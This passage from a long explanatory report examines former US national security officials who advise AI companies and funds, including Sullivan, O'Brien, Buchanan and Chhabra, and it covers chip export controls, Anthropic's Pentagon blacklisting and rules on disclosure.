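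Kuttner also offers a benign interpretation. Sullivan had no background in AI and was teaching a Harvard course on AI policy, and teaching a subject is a good way to learn it. D.E. Shaw is interested in AI too, so the two may be learning from each other. Kuttner considers the arrangement tame by the standards of Trump's Washington and would much rather have Sullivan in charge of AI policy than the people now in charge of it. But he would prefer Sullivan to give up outside retainers and points to other Biden officials who have not taken corporate work, such as the antitrust enforcers Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter.

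Kuttner's suspicion about access is almost impossible to test from published work, because the fund could get everything it paid for in a phone call in 2029 even if Sullivan never changed a word of his writing. It is easier to check whether Sullivan is softening his views, since that should show in what he publishes. Kuttner thinks Sullivan does this in the Foreign Affairs essay, which reminds Kuttner of the "options papers" that staff prepare for politicians. He suggests that Sullivan may be keeping his own options open.

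### Eight possible futures

Sullivan wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. They argue that every confident AI policy depends on assumptions about the future that its supporters rarely state. For example, supporters of a huge national project to build superintelligence assume that superintelligence is possible and that rivals could not quickly copy it. If either assumption is wrong, the project could waste a huge amount of money.

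To bring out these assumptions, they ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some tasks, poor at others and limited for a long time?
- Will rivals find it easy to copy breakthroughs, for example by stealing a model or training their own on its outputs?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it plan to imitate American models and sell cheap versions?

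Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

| AI progress | Catching up | China | Washington's main task | Use of export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project | As tight as officials can enforce |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect a long lead and earn other countries' trust | No specific advice |
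| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defenses against AI-enabled threats | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses and safeguards | No specific advice |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily and spread American systems early | Valuable, if they don't block American sales to other countries |
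| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to make AI safe and widely beneficial | No specific advice |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own | Less useful, and harmful in extreme cases |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default | No specific advice |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the most dangerous of the other worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed. Sullivan and Feldman never say which world they think most likely, so Kuttner is right that they avoid a firm position. But a method for making decisions under uncertainty has to leave that choice open, and naming one world would make the essay less useful to people who disagree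 with Sullivan.

The essay also describes scenarios in which export controls on chips, one of his main achievements in office, would achieve little or even backfire. If he cared only about defending his record, he would probably have left those scenarios out.

### Chip controls and the Nvidia test

Sullivan was far less cautious in an interview the same month for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Sullivan called the decision "a gift to China".

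He argued that China has enough electricity, money and talent for advanced AI but not enough chips. He cited the head of DeepSeek, who has repeatedly named computing power as the company's main constraint. More chips would let Chinese companies train better models, and would let Alibaba and Tencent build data centers abroad and sell Chinese AI services to the rest of the world.

Sullivan didn't accept that American chipmakers need Chinese customers. Nvidia had complained in 2022 that the export controls would cost it a lot of money. By his estimate, it was worth less than $400 billion then and several trillion three years later. Nvidia was able to thrive under the controls, though it might have earned even more with China as a customer. Sullivan also predicted that Chinese companies would learn from American chips and eventually drive American chipmakers out of the market, as he thinks happened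 with electric cars.

Kuttner's own evidence makes it harder to attribute these opinions to D.E. Shaw. He lists Nvidia as the fund's largest investment, followed by Microsoft, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD. If Sullivan were arguing to raise the value of those shares, he would be unlikely to campaign against a sale that Nvidia's chief executive had spent months persuading Trump to allow. Sullivan held the same view in 2022, when he worked in the White House, and D.E. Shaw hired him as a consultant even though his best-known AI policy had restricted Nvidia's sales. On this issue there is no sign of an influence effect or a selection effect.

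The test is weaker than it looks, however, because the holdings are a poor guide to what D.E. Shaw wants from Washington. The fund is well known as a "quant" firm, meaning it relies on mathematical models to decide what to trade. Such models typically identify small patterns in the prices of many securities. A position may last for months or only minutes, so a list of quarter-end holdings can be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

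The quarterly lists that American investment managers file also leave out short positions, which are bets that a share will fall. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of Nvidia shares and has bet the same amount against other chipmakers. It profits if Nvidia does better than its competitors, even if new export controls hurt them all. A reader who saw only the Nvidia shares would wrongly conclude that the fund wanted looser controls. Because Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world, it would also appear near the top of almost any large portfolio of American shares, whatever the owner thought of AI.

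Even the visible holdings would not all benefit from the same policy on export controls. Sullivan and Feldman write that the controls have acted as an implicit subsidy for American and allied companies, which is more plausible for Microsoft than for Nvidia. A fund that owned both would have no obvious reason to favor or oppose the controls.

D.E. Shaw might be more interested in predicting government policy than in changing it. A former national security adviser can explain how the White House is likely to react to a crisis over Taiwan, and a trader who predicts the decision correctly can make money whichever way it goes. If Sullivan does this for the fund, his published opinions matter little to it. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Harvard does not describe his duties.

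Sullivan's reputation gives him a more obvious private interest in defending the controls. They were partly his work and Trump was dismantling them, which would explain his defense of them even without a paying client. He told The Verge that when he ran a planning exercise in 2022 on an AI race with China, including the possible arrival of AGI, his team never considered that Washington might loosen the controls itself. He said this may have been "a failure of imagination".

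### O'Brien and American Global Strategies

O'Brien and Alexander Gray, who had been chief of staff of Trump's National Security Council, founded American Global Strategies (AGS) after leaving government. The firm advises companies on how politics and policy will affect their business. Its other senior figures have included Scott Morrison, a former prime minister of Australia, and advisers who once worked in intelligence, trade and defense.

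Several of O'Brien's own ties are public. Booz Allen, a large technology contractor to the US government, announced in June 2025 that he was joining its board (Booz Allen 2025). The following month he became an adviser to the intelligence firm Strider, and GovCon Wire reported that he would help advance its AI strategy. Booz Allen is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so it has to report what it pays its directors. A critic can look up the payment and ask whether O'Brien's support for military AI would benefit the company.

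O'Brien has also returned to advising the government. Trump appointed him to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board in March 2025, and according to American Global Strategies, the speaker of the House appointed him to the Commission on the National Defense Strategy in May 2026. He is therefore only partly a former official, since he can advise the president on intelligence while his firm advises companies on what the government is likely to do.

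O'Brien has argued under his own name against broad export controls since at least January 2025. In *America Cannot Surrender Its AI Dominance* (2025), published in The National Interest, he attacked a rule that the Biden administration was about to issue on AI exports worldwide. He predicted that if American companies could not sell freely to partners and allies, Huawei would supply those countries instead and gain the global monopoly it had once sought in 5G mobile networks. He published *Export Controls Aren’t Enough to Beat China’s AI* (2025) in the same magazine that July.

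The January op-ed appeared the same month as Amodei and Pottinger's call for stronger controls. Pottinger had been O'Brien's deputy in the White House and belonged to the same party, but the two disagreed about chips.

### The paper on AI and China

AGS made a broader case in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, published on May 15, 2026. It is the only AI strategy paper from that year in the AI section of the firm's website, which has two copies. Both credit the firm and no individual author. O'Brien chairs AGS and probably agrees with the paper, which resembles his op-eds. But nothing shows that he wrote it, so it would be wrong to quote it as his.

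American Global Strategies (2026) presents the paper as a way to build on Trump's AI Action Plan. The firm thinks the AI race will be won by the country that innovates fastest and persuades the rest of the world to adopt its chips, cloud services and models. It describes China as a dangerous adversary that is catching up quickly, partly by giving away good models. But it warns that trying to slow China or protect America's lead with "heavy-handed interventions" would probably backfire.

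The firm argues that a ban on exporting American chips hurts China most while China has no substitute for them. As Chinese chips improve, the ban does less harm to China and more to American companies, which lose customers to Huawei. The firm thinks that controls on general-purpose AI "may already have outlived their usefulness". It would keep narrow controls on the most sensitive technologies and let the president adjust them. It also predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will have "a significant presence in the Chinese market", which amounts to an argument for American companies to sell there.

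Sullivan and Feldman's scheme helps explain the disagreement. AGS describes AI as a general-purpose technology, does not discuss superintelligence, and believes that China is racing and can catch up fast. Those answers match the seventh row of the table, where Sullivan himself accepts that controls are less useful and can sometimes backfire. In the interview he assumed that catching up is hard because chips are scarce. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how soon China can make enough good AI chips. Production figures and tests of Huawei's chips are far more relevant to that question than either man's clients.

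The Trump administration has since moved somewhat toward Sullivan's position. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) describes rules from November 16 that restrict overseas data centers and aim to prevent smuggling. Sullivan had warned in January about Chinese companies using American chips in data centers abroad. AGS could reply that it wanted the president to be able to make this kind of adjustment.

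Many of the paper's other proposals would please large technology companies. AGS wants Congress to block conflicting state AI laws for five to ten years and to protect developers' use of copyrighted material for training. It also wants lighter antitrust enforcement, quicker permits for data centers and power plants, and more visas for skilled workers. Most of these ideas were common among Republicans and technology executives with no connection to AGS, and several were already in Trump's plan.

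The firm's business interest is mixed. It sells advice on complicated regulations, so the sweeping deregulation it recommends would give companies fewer reasons to hire it. But export controls that the president can change at will would make it more valuable to hire people who know how his White House makes decisions.

### Whether the firm has AI or chip clients

American Global Strategies (AGS) said on the industries page of its website in October 2025 that it provided counsel to "major participants in the AI sector, spanning both hardware and software". It also described a separate semiconductor practice, but only explained what it could offer such companies. A later version of the site, *Strategic Geopolitical Advisory for Executive Leadership*, includes praise from an unnamed senior executive at a "Semiconductor Company" for the firm's speed in interpreting government developments.

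None of these statements identifies a client. The testimonial suggests that AGS has worked for at least one chip company, but it is an undated, anonymous quotation in an advertisement. It could come from a company that makes AI chips, simple chips for cars, or neither in the United States. These companies would want different policies. A maker of AI chips might want to sell to China, while a maker of car chips might want protection from Chinese competitors.

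The public evidence doesn't show whether AGS had a client with a stake in looser chip controls when it published the paper, or whether any client paid for the paper or saw a draft. Any suggestion that the paper reflects the wishes of Nvidia or another chipmaker would be a guess.

Lobbying records are unlikely to identify the clients of American Global Strategies (AGS). The firm stated in November 2025 that it does no federal lobbying that would require it to register, and that it will not take on work that would require it to register as a foreign agent. A search of those registers would therefore find no client list, however many AI clients the firm had. In September 2025 AGS also announced a partnership with Checkmate Government Relations, which could offer the same clients help with government relations. If a client hired Checkmate to lobby, the resulting filings would name the client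 but need not mention that it also used AGS.

### What readers can learn when clients are secret

Consultants often have honest reasons for keeping clients confidential. A company deciding whether to leave China would not want its Chinese partners to learn that it had sought advice. If a firm published its clients' names, many would hire a competitor instead.

Readers can still check the arguments. They can look up whether Huawei is exporting AI chips in large numbers, and compare O'Brien's writing from early 2025 with his firm's paper from the following year. He opposed the Biden rule before the paper appeared, but readers can't tell whether he held that view before he had any clients with an interest in the issue, because nobody outside the firm knows when such clients arrived. Sullivan's record allows a much better comparison, since he imposed chip controls as a government official and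 later defended them as a consultant.

Secrecy about clients also hides what an author leaves out. A consultancy might publish ten papers on competition with China that never mention a practice that embarrasses its largest client. Even if each paper were accurate and sincere, readers would need to know the client's name to notice the omission.

Sullivan drew criticism partly because Harvard's limited disclosure named a client, D.E. Shaw. Kuttner could then ask awkward questions about the firm's investments, and others could reply that Sullivan's views on Nvidia fit Kuttner's suspicion badly. The AGS website names no clients, so neither O'Brien's critics nor his defenders can use it to examine his ties in the same way.

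A firm could tell readers much more without naming its clients. AGS could have added a note to its paper stating whether any current client sells AI chips or would gain from looser export controls, and whether a client had paid for the work or read it in advance. Disclosing such a tie would not prove that the firm had changed its advice to suit a client, but readers would know to look for a second opinion on how fast Chinese chips are improving.

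## Former Biden officials and Anthropic

Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in Joe Biden's White House from 2021 to 2025, also advises private companies. He has disclosed in print that Anthropic is one of them, whereas Robert O'Brien has not named any of his. Tarun Chhabra, who worked with Buchanan in the White House, now runs Anthropic's national security policy. Critics of Eric Schmidt and of OpenAI's recruits mostly suspect them of promoting military contracts. Anthropic's critics, many of them on the political right or opposed to AI regulation, instead say that the company and its early funders have spread alarm about AI through friendly officials and experts, and that this has produced support for regulation and export controls.

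### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should protect the public end up serving the companies they apply to. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of seeking it in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

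Sacks brought up former officials the following March. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, had said in 2024 that Biden officials planned to leave AI to two or three large companies under government control. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that Sacks endorsed Andreessen's account and added that the Biden AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic. Sacks did not show that the people Anthropic hired were the officials Andreessen had met, or that they had favored such a plan.

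Later that month Sacks made a more careful argument on a podcast, which MRC Free Speech America (2026) also covered. He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell chips abroad. He allowed that the company's motives might be ideological, but he thought such a system would help large companies whatever the motives, because new competitors could not cope with it.

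Some of the earliest critics were academics who wanted more regulation of existing AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through a nonprofit called Horizon. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts with this funding would promote licenses for advanced AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic could afford more easily than smaller companies. One of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

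A spokesman for Open Philanthropy called the idea that money motivated its staff or grantees "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Critics expected Anthropic to profit from licensing, but Clark, one of its founders, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because he said it looked like "picking winners". Anthropic may have changed its position since then.

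Critics on the left, such as the Revolving Door Project, expect the same hires to weaken regulation and win contracts instead.

### What the Matheny documents show

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner made the charge more specific, using documents about Jason Matheny obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, who now runs RAND, held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Before that, he had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

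The documents show that Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET to the White House to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than CSET's donors funded his work there.

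Those donors link the former officials to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around when Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

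The Examiner infers the conflict of interest from this sequence of events. It cites no message in which Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked the White House for a policy. Its evidence that Anthropic wanted the controls dates from more than two years after Biden imposed them. Anthropic had not released a product when the controls began in October 2022, so it had no sales to protect from Chinese competitors, although an investor could have been anticipating future sales.

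Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had gone further in 2024, claiming in letters to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" to hold back competitors. The Examiner quoted him but was more careful, writing that ties to CSET did not prove that donors had dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It noted that this selection effect still gives rich people's preferences more weight in policy debates.

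Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND for comment from Matheny but printed no reply. CSET had told Politico in 2023 that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

That year, Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from those shares, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and it funds some groups that work on AI policy.

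Matheny had a direct tie to Anthropic only after he left the White House. In September 2023 he became one of the first five members of a trust that elects some of the company's directors and was due to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the members as "financially disinterested". In October 2023 Politico reported that Matheny had recently recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post. A RAND spokesman said the organization had reviewed his seat on the trust for conflicts.

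Matheny resigned from the trust in December 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the company's explanation that he wanted to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work. Readers of his advice on licensing that fall had good reason to want to know about his seat on the trust. The seat was a much closer connection to Anthropic than the one the Examiner traced through CSET's donors.

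### Chhabra and the advisory council

Chhabra coordinated policy on technology competition with China for Biden's National Security Council. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan names him as part of a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was important. The group spent two years getting the chip controls into place. Chhabra supported the controls well before Anthropic employed him, so his job there cannot be the original reason for his view.

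In a podcast for FSI, Stanford's international studies institute, he said he prepares policymakers for coming advances in AI and tries to get the best technology to the US government and its closest allies. Preparing policymakers may involve alarming people about AI, and getting the technology to governments helps Anthropic sell it.

Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reported that Anthropic's hiring of Democrats in 2025 had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, and that the company then looked for a Republican to run its government relations. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, reports that Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026, one of them to its board. The Revolving Door Project says the company also hired a lobbying firm with links to Trump and gave $250,000 to the Republican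 Attorneys General Association.

Anthropic announced a bipartisan national security advisory council on August 27, 2025. ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Launches National Security & Public Sector Advisory Council* lists its eleven members.

| Member | Government background | Other position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator from Missouri | Director of a healthcare company and a cyber company |
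| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council and State Department | Head of the Center for a New American Security |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | None listed |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Chief executive of Wolverine Global |
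| Josh Hodges | Adviser to congressional leaders | Senior director at the telecom company VEON |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | None listed |
| Mike Kuiken | Adviser to congressional leaders | Fellow at the Hoover Institution |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA | None listed |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | Chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems |
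| Jon Tester | Senator from Montana | Fellow at the University of Chicago |

The council was to build partnerships with government, look for uses of AI in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and scientific research, and help develop industry standards. Anthropic had signed its $200 million Pentagon agreement the month before, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way to secure a place in the government AI market. Except for the standards, these tasks have little to do with regulation, and none concerns export controls.

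ExecutiveBiz does not mention pay, so readers can't tell, as with Nakasone, whether the members have a financial interest or only an affiliation. Either would be worth disclosing in an article about AI policy.

Fontaine's position is the most delicate, because he sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors and runs a think tank that publishes on AI. Paul Scharre, who criticized the Pentagon's later blacklisting of Anthropic, works for that think tank. Scharre has studied military AI for years and may well have reached his view independently, but readers should know about his employer's connection to the company. There is a similar overlap at Matheny's old center, CSET. Its *Advisory Board* lists Joel Meyer, a former Biden homeland security official who runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies.

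### Buchanan before and after Anthropic

Buchanan is a good test of the charge because he wrote about AI both before he joined the White House and after he began advising Anthropic. In the summer of 2020, he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should focus less on data and more on computing power, a view that leads naturally to chip controls. Anthropic could not have paid him to make that argument because the company did not yet exist.

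The comparison is imperfect because Buchanan was already working at CSET, which received funding from Open Philanthropy, in 2020. He also told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical evidence for his view was a paper published that year by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. The paper measured how AI improves with more computing power. Amodei therefore influenced Buchanan, but through published research that other scientists could check.

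Buchanan called his position on chip controls inside the White House "maximalist". He wanted tighter and earlier limits on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory than Biden imposed, and said that Jake Sullivan had to balance other concerns. He also thought the controls made sense without any assumption about AGI, because China could use the same chips for nuclear weapons research and codebreaking.

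In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025) proposed a closer partnership between the government and AI companies. The government would help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. The companies would help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use AI, and explain the technology to officials who have to regulate it. Collins had also worked on technology at the National Security Council.

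Buchanan and Collins worried that America could invent the best AI and still fall behind militarily. They wrote that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany was the first to master its use. They criticized Trump for loosening chip controls, driving away foreign students and failing to build enough power plants.

Foreign Affairs published a clear disclosure in the body of the essay. Just after citing an Anthropic estimate that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, the authors wrote that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, "including Anthropic", so readers learn of the tie where it is relevant. But his biography on the first page mentions only his university and White House posts, and the disclosure omits what he does for Anthropic and whether the company pays him.

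Almost all of the essay's main proposals would benefit Anthropic, but they are not the ones Anthropic's critics on the right would predict. Buchanan and Collins discuss AI-designed pathogens and accidents only near the end, and they say the government would have to consider "sweeping regulations" if a single user could cause a catastrophe. They ask for much more help for the industry than regulation of it, which fits the Revolving Door Project's suspicions better than Sacks's.

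Buchanan sounded more urgent in May 2026, when he and Dean Ball published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* in the New York Times. They wrote that AI already posed risks to national security, that AI systems would help design more powerful ones, and that Washington had no strong plan. They thought leaders of both parties could support their proposals.

Ball, who had worked for Trump, also put his name to this warning, though Anthropic's critics might see it as the alarm they complain about. The essay opens by introducing the two men as members of different parties who had guided AI policy under different presidents. If Buchanan was still advising Anthropic, readers also needed to know that. Ball joined OpenAI the following month.

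### How Chhabra and Baker describe China

The guests on the Stanford FSI podcast were Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who holds the equivalent job at OpenAI. Both had worked for Biden on national security, as had the host, Colin Kahl, who introduced them as good friends. Chhabra and Baker have had such similar careers that any disagreement between them might come from working for different companies.

Chhabra put America's lead at six to nine months, and Baker put it at around six. Both objected to Chinese companies distilling the outputs of American models. Chhabra thought the lead would be nearer 18 months without this distillation, which he called "industrial espionage" and compared to China's use of subsidies to capture other industries.

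Baker was milder, saying OpenAI distills its own models and lets developers do some distillation, and that only unauthorized copying worried her. She thought China's talented researchers would have very capable models even without such copying. Her main concern was that the copies often lack the original's safeguards. When Kahl asked whether Washington might restrict Chinese models, she talked about finding a common way to test models from every country.

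Chhabra defended export controls with Sullivan's argument that chips are what China lacks, and said China might be ahead without the controls. "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen," he said. Kahl did not ask Baker the same question, so the podcast is poor evidence of her views on chips.

These differences partly match the companies' positions. Anthropic has long campaigned for chip controls, while OpenAI has released an open model and has a reason not to portray all copying as sinister. But Chhabra had spent years designing the controls, and Baker had held a broader policy job at the Pentagon, so they might have sounded much the same if they had swapped employers.

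They agreed about most other things. Both wanted the government to test powerful models and hire more experts to do it. Both were also enthusiastic about military AI. Baker talked about logistics, health care and helping commanders handle large amounts of data, while Chhabra said it could help the armed forces see the battlefield more clearly and help the country catch up with China in defense manufacturing.

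### The dispute with the Pentagon

Chhabra was still promoting military AI months after the Pentagon blacklisted his company. The dispute began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, says Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new terms.

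Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that AI could assemble scattered data about any American into a complete picture of that person's life, and that the law had not caught up. He objected more narrowly to fully autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day be vital to national defense but which current models were too unreliable to control. He offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

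The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The label also keeps contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Nakasone was among those who objected.

Judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views. But Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel supply chain risk designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks.

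Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

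The dispute shows that AI companies do not always want more military business on any terms. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands even though it knew from the Pentagon's threats that it could lose contracts. An author who wanted to please Anthropic in March 2026 would have defended limits on military AI.

Anthropic's case is a weaker counterexample to the claim that ties to AI companies favor procurement in general, because Anthropic wanted nearly all of the Pentagon's business and gave it up over two exceptions. In the same statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks and that it wanted to keep serving the armed forces. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises models that "refuse less" when they handle classified information.

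Buchanan had supported similar limits before the dispute. *The AI Grand Bargain* said a 2024 presidential memorandum's protections against domestic surveillance were "essential" to earning the trust of AI developers and the public. He had worked on that memorandum in the White House, so he held this view before he disclosed any work for Anthropic.

The council's record is also some evidence that former officials cannot reliably deliver contracts. Trump issued his order exactly six months after Anthropic announced the council, and its eleven well-connected members had not been able to prevent it.

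### Which policies help Anthropic and which cost it

Anthropic's interests are too mixed for an author's tie to the company to predict every recommendation.

| Policy | How Anthropic gains | What it costs Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | Weaker Chinese competitors | Little directly |
| Refusing service to Chinese-linked companies | Less copying of its models | Several hundred million dollars in revenue, by Amodei's account |
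| Faster permits for power plants and data centers | More computing power | Higher energy bills, if companies pay for construction |
| More visas for skilled workers | Easier hiring | Little |
| Government help against foreign spies | Better protection | Stricter security requirements |
| Military use of AI | Sales | Pressure to drop its limits |
| Bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Possibly more trust from staff and customers | Its Pentagon business |
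| Testing or licensing of new models | An advantage over startups that cannot afford it | Delays and compliance costs |
| Slowing frontier AI development | Possibly a longer time in the lead | Slower improvement of its own products |

Sacks's argument depends mainly on the row about testing and licensing. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports limits on AI, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported a separate gift from Amodei. But rules that only rich companies could afford would also protect OpenAI from startups. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI has lobbied to override state AI laws, and that its executives have funded a political group that supports industry-friendly candidates. The two companies have much the same reason to want protection but have chosen opposite sides, so that reason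 alone can't explain Anthropic's position.

Anthropic could also afford to take some of these positions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described a company isolated within its industry but worth $965 billion, with models near the top of most independent rankings. The maximum value of its lost Pentagon agreement was tiny by comparison, although the ban on contractors may have cost it more. In July 2026 Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including its rivals, in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. A pause might benefit the company in the lead, but many of the signers worked for companies behind it and would not obviously benefit.

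National security controls can also hurt the company that asks for them. In June 2026 the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using the company's two newest models. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* described critics who thought Anthropic was getting what it had asked for. The administration lifted the restrictions after the company added safeguards, but by then Anthropic had withdrawn the models from consumers.

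## What former officials must disclose

No law required Ben Buchanan to tell readers of Foreign Affairs that he advises Anthropic. American ethics law restricts what officials do in office, whom they contact afterward and how they lobby. It leaves former officials almost entirely free to publish, so readers usually learn about an author's ties only if the author or an editor discloses them.

The table lists what a hypothetical three-star Army general would have to disclose at each stage of her career. She helps choose the Army's AI software, then retires, joins the board of an AI company and writes a magazine essay urging the Army to buy more AI. Later she sits on a federal commission and then returns to the Pentagon as a civilian.

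| Stage | What she discloses | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving as a general | Assets, outside income, debts and larger stock trades | Ethics officials | Yes, on request |
| Discussing a job with the company | The company's name | Ethics officials | Not routinely |
| Retiring | A final financial report | Ethics officials | Yes, on request |
| Joining the board | Her plans, if the company is a defense contractor and she worked on a large purchase in office | Pentagon ethics lawyers | No |
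| Publishing the essay | Whatever the magazine asks | The editor | Only if the magazine prints it |
| Serving part-time on a commission | Assets and outside positions | Ethics officials | Usually not |
| Returning to a senior civilian post | Assets, income, past employers and most major clients | Ethics officials and the Senate | Yes, usually online |

### In office

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars a serving general from working on any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her finances or those of her spouse, her minor children or any company with which she is negotiating a job. Particular matters include contracts but usually not broad policies. She could not help choose a supplier whose shares she owned, but she could normally tell Congress that the armed forces need more AI.

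Financial filings let outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Levinthal (2026) used one in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* to report that Michael Obadal, the Army undersecretary, had bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon, though none with the Army. An Army spokesman said Obadal bought the shares as any member of the public could. If a retired official had made the same purchase, the public could not have looked it up.

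Civilians from industry must also make written promises before they take office. Emil Michael, a technology executive whom Trump had nominated as the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, signed an ethics agreement in March 2025. The Office of Government Ethics (2025) publishes such agreements. Michael promised to resign from about 30 companies and to sell his interests in more than 30 funds and stocks, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, within 90 days of his confirmation.

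He could keep some other investments, including shares in the AI search company Perplexity and the AI chipmaker Cerebras, if he stayed out of matters affecting them. The Pentagon decided that staying out of matters involving Cerebras would not stop him from doing his job. He also agreed to avoid specific matters involving companies he had recently served, in most cases for one or two years.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked Michael to accept wider recusals. Her concern looked more serious in 2026, when he publicly led the push to punish Anthropic. Gizmodo, citing an investigation by The Lever, reported that he had disclosed $2 million to $10 million of stock in Perplexity, an Anthropic competitor. His recusal promise clearly applied to a Perplexity contract, but it is less clear whether it applied to a dispute with Anthropic, since Anthropic's trouble might help Perplexity only slightly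 or not at all.

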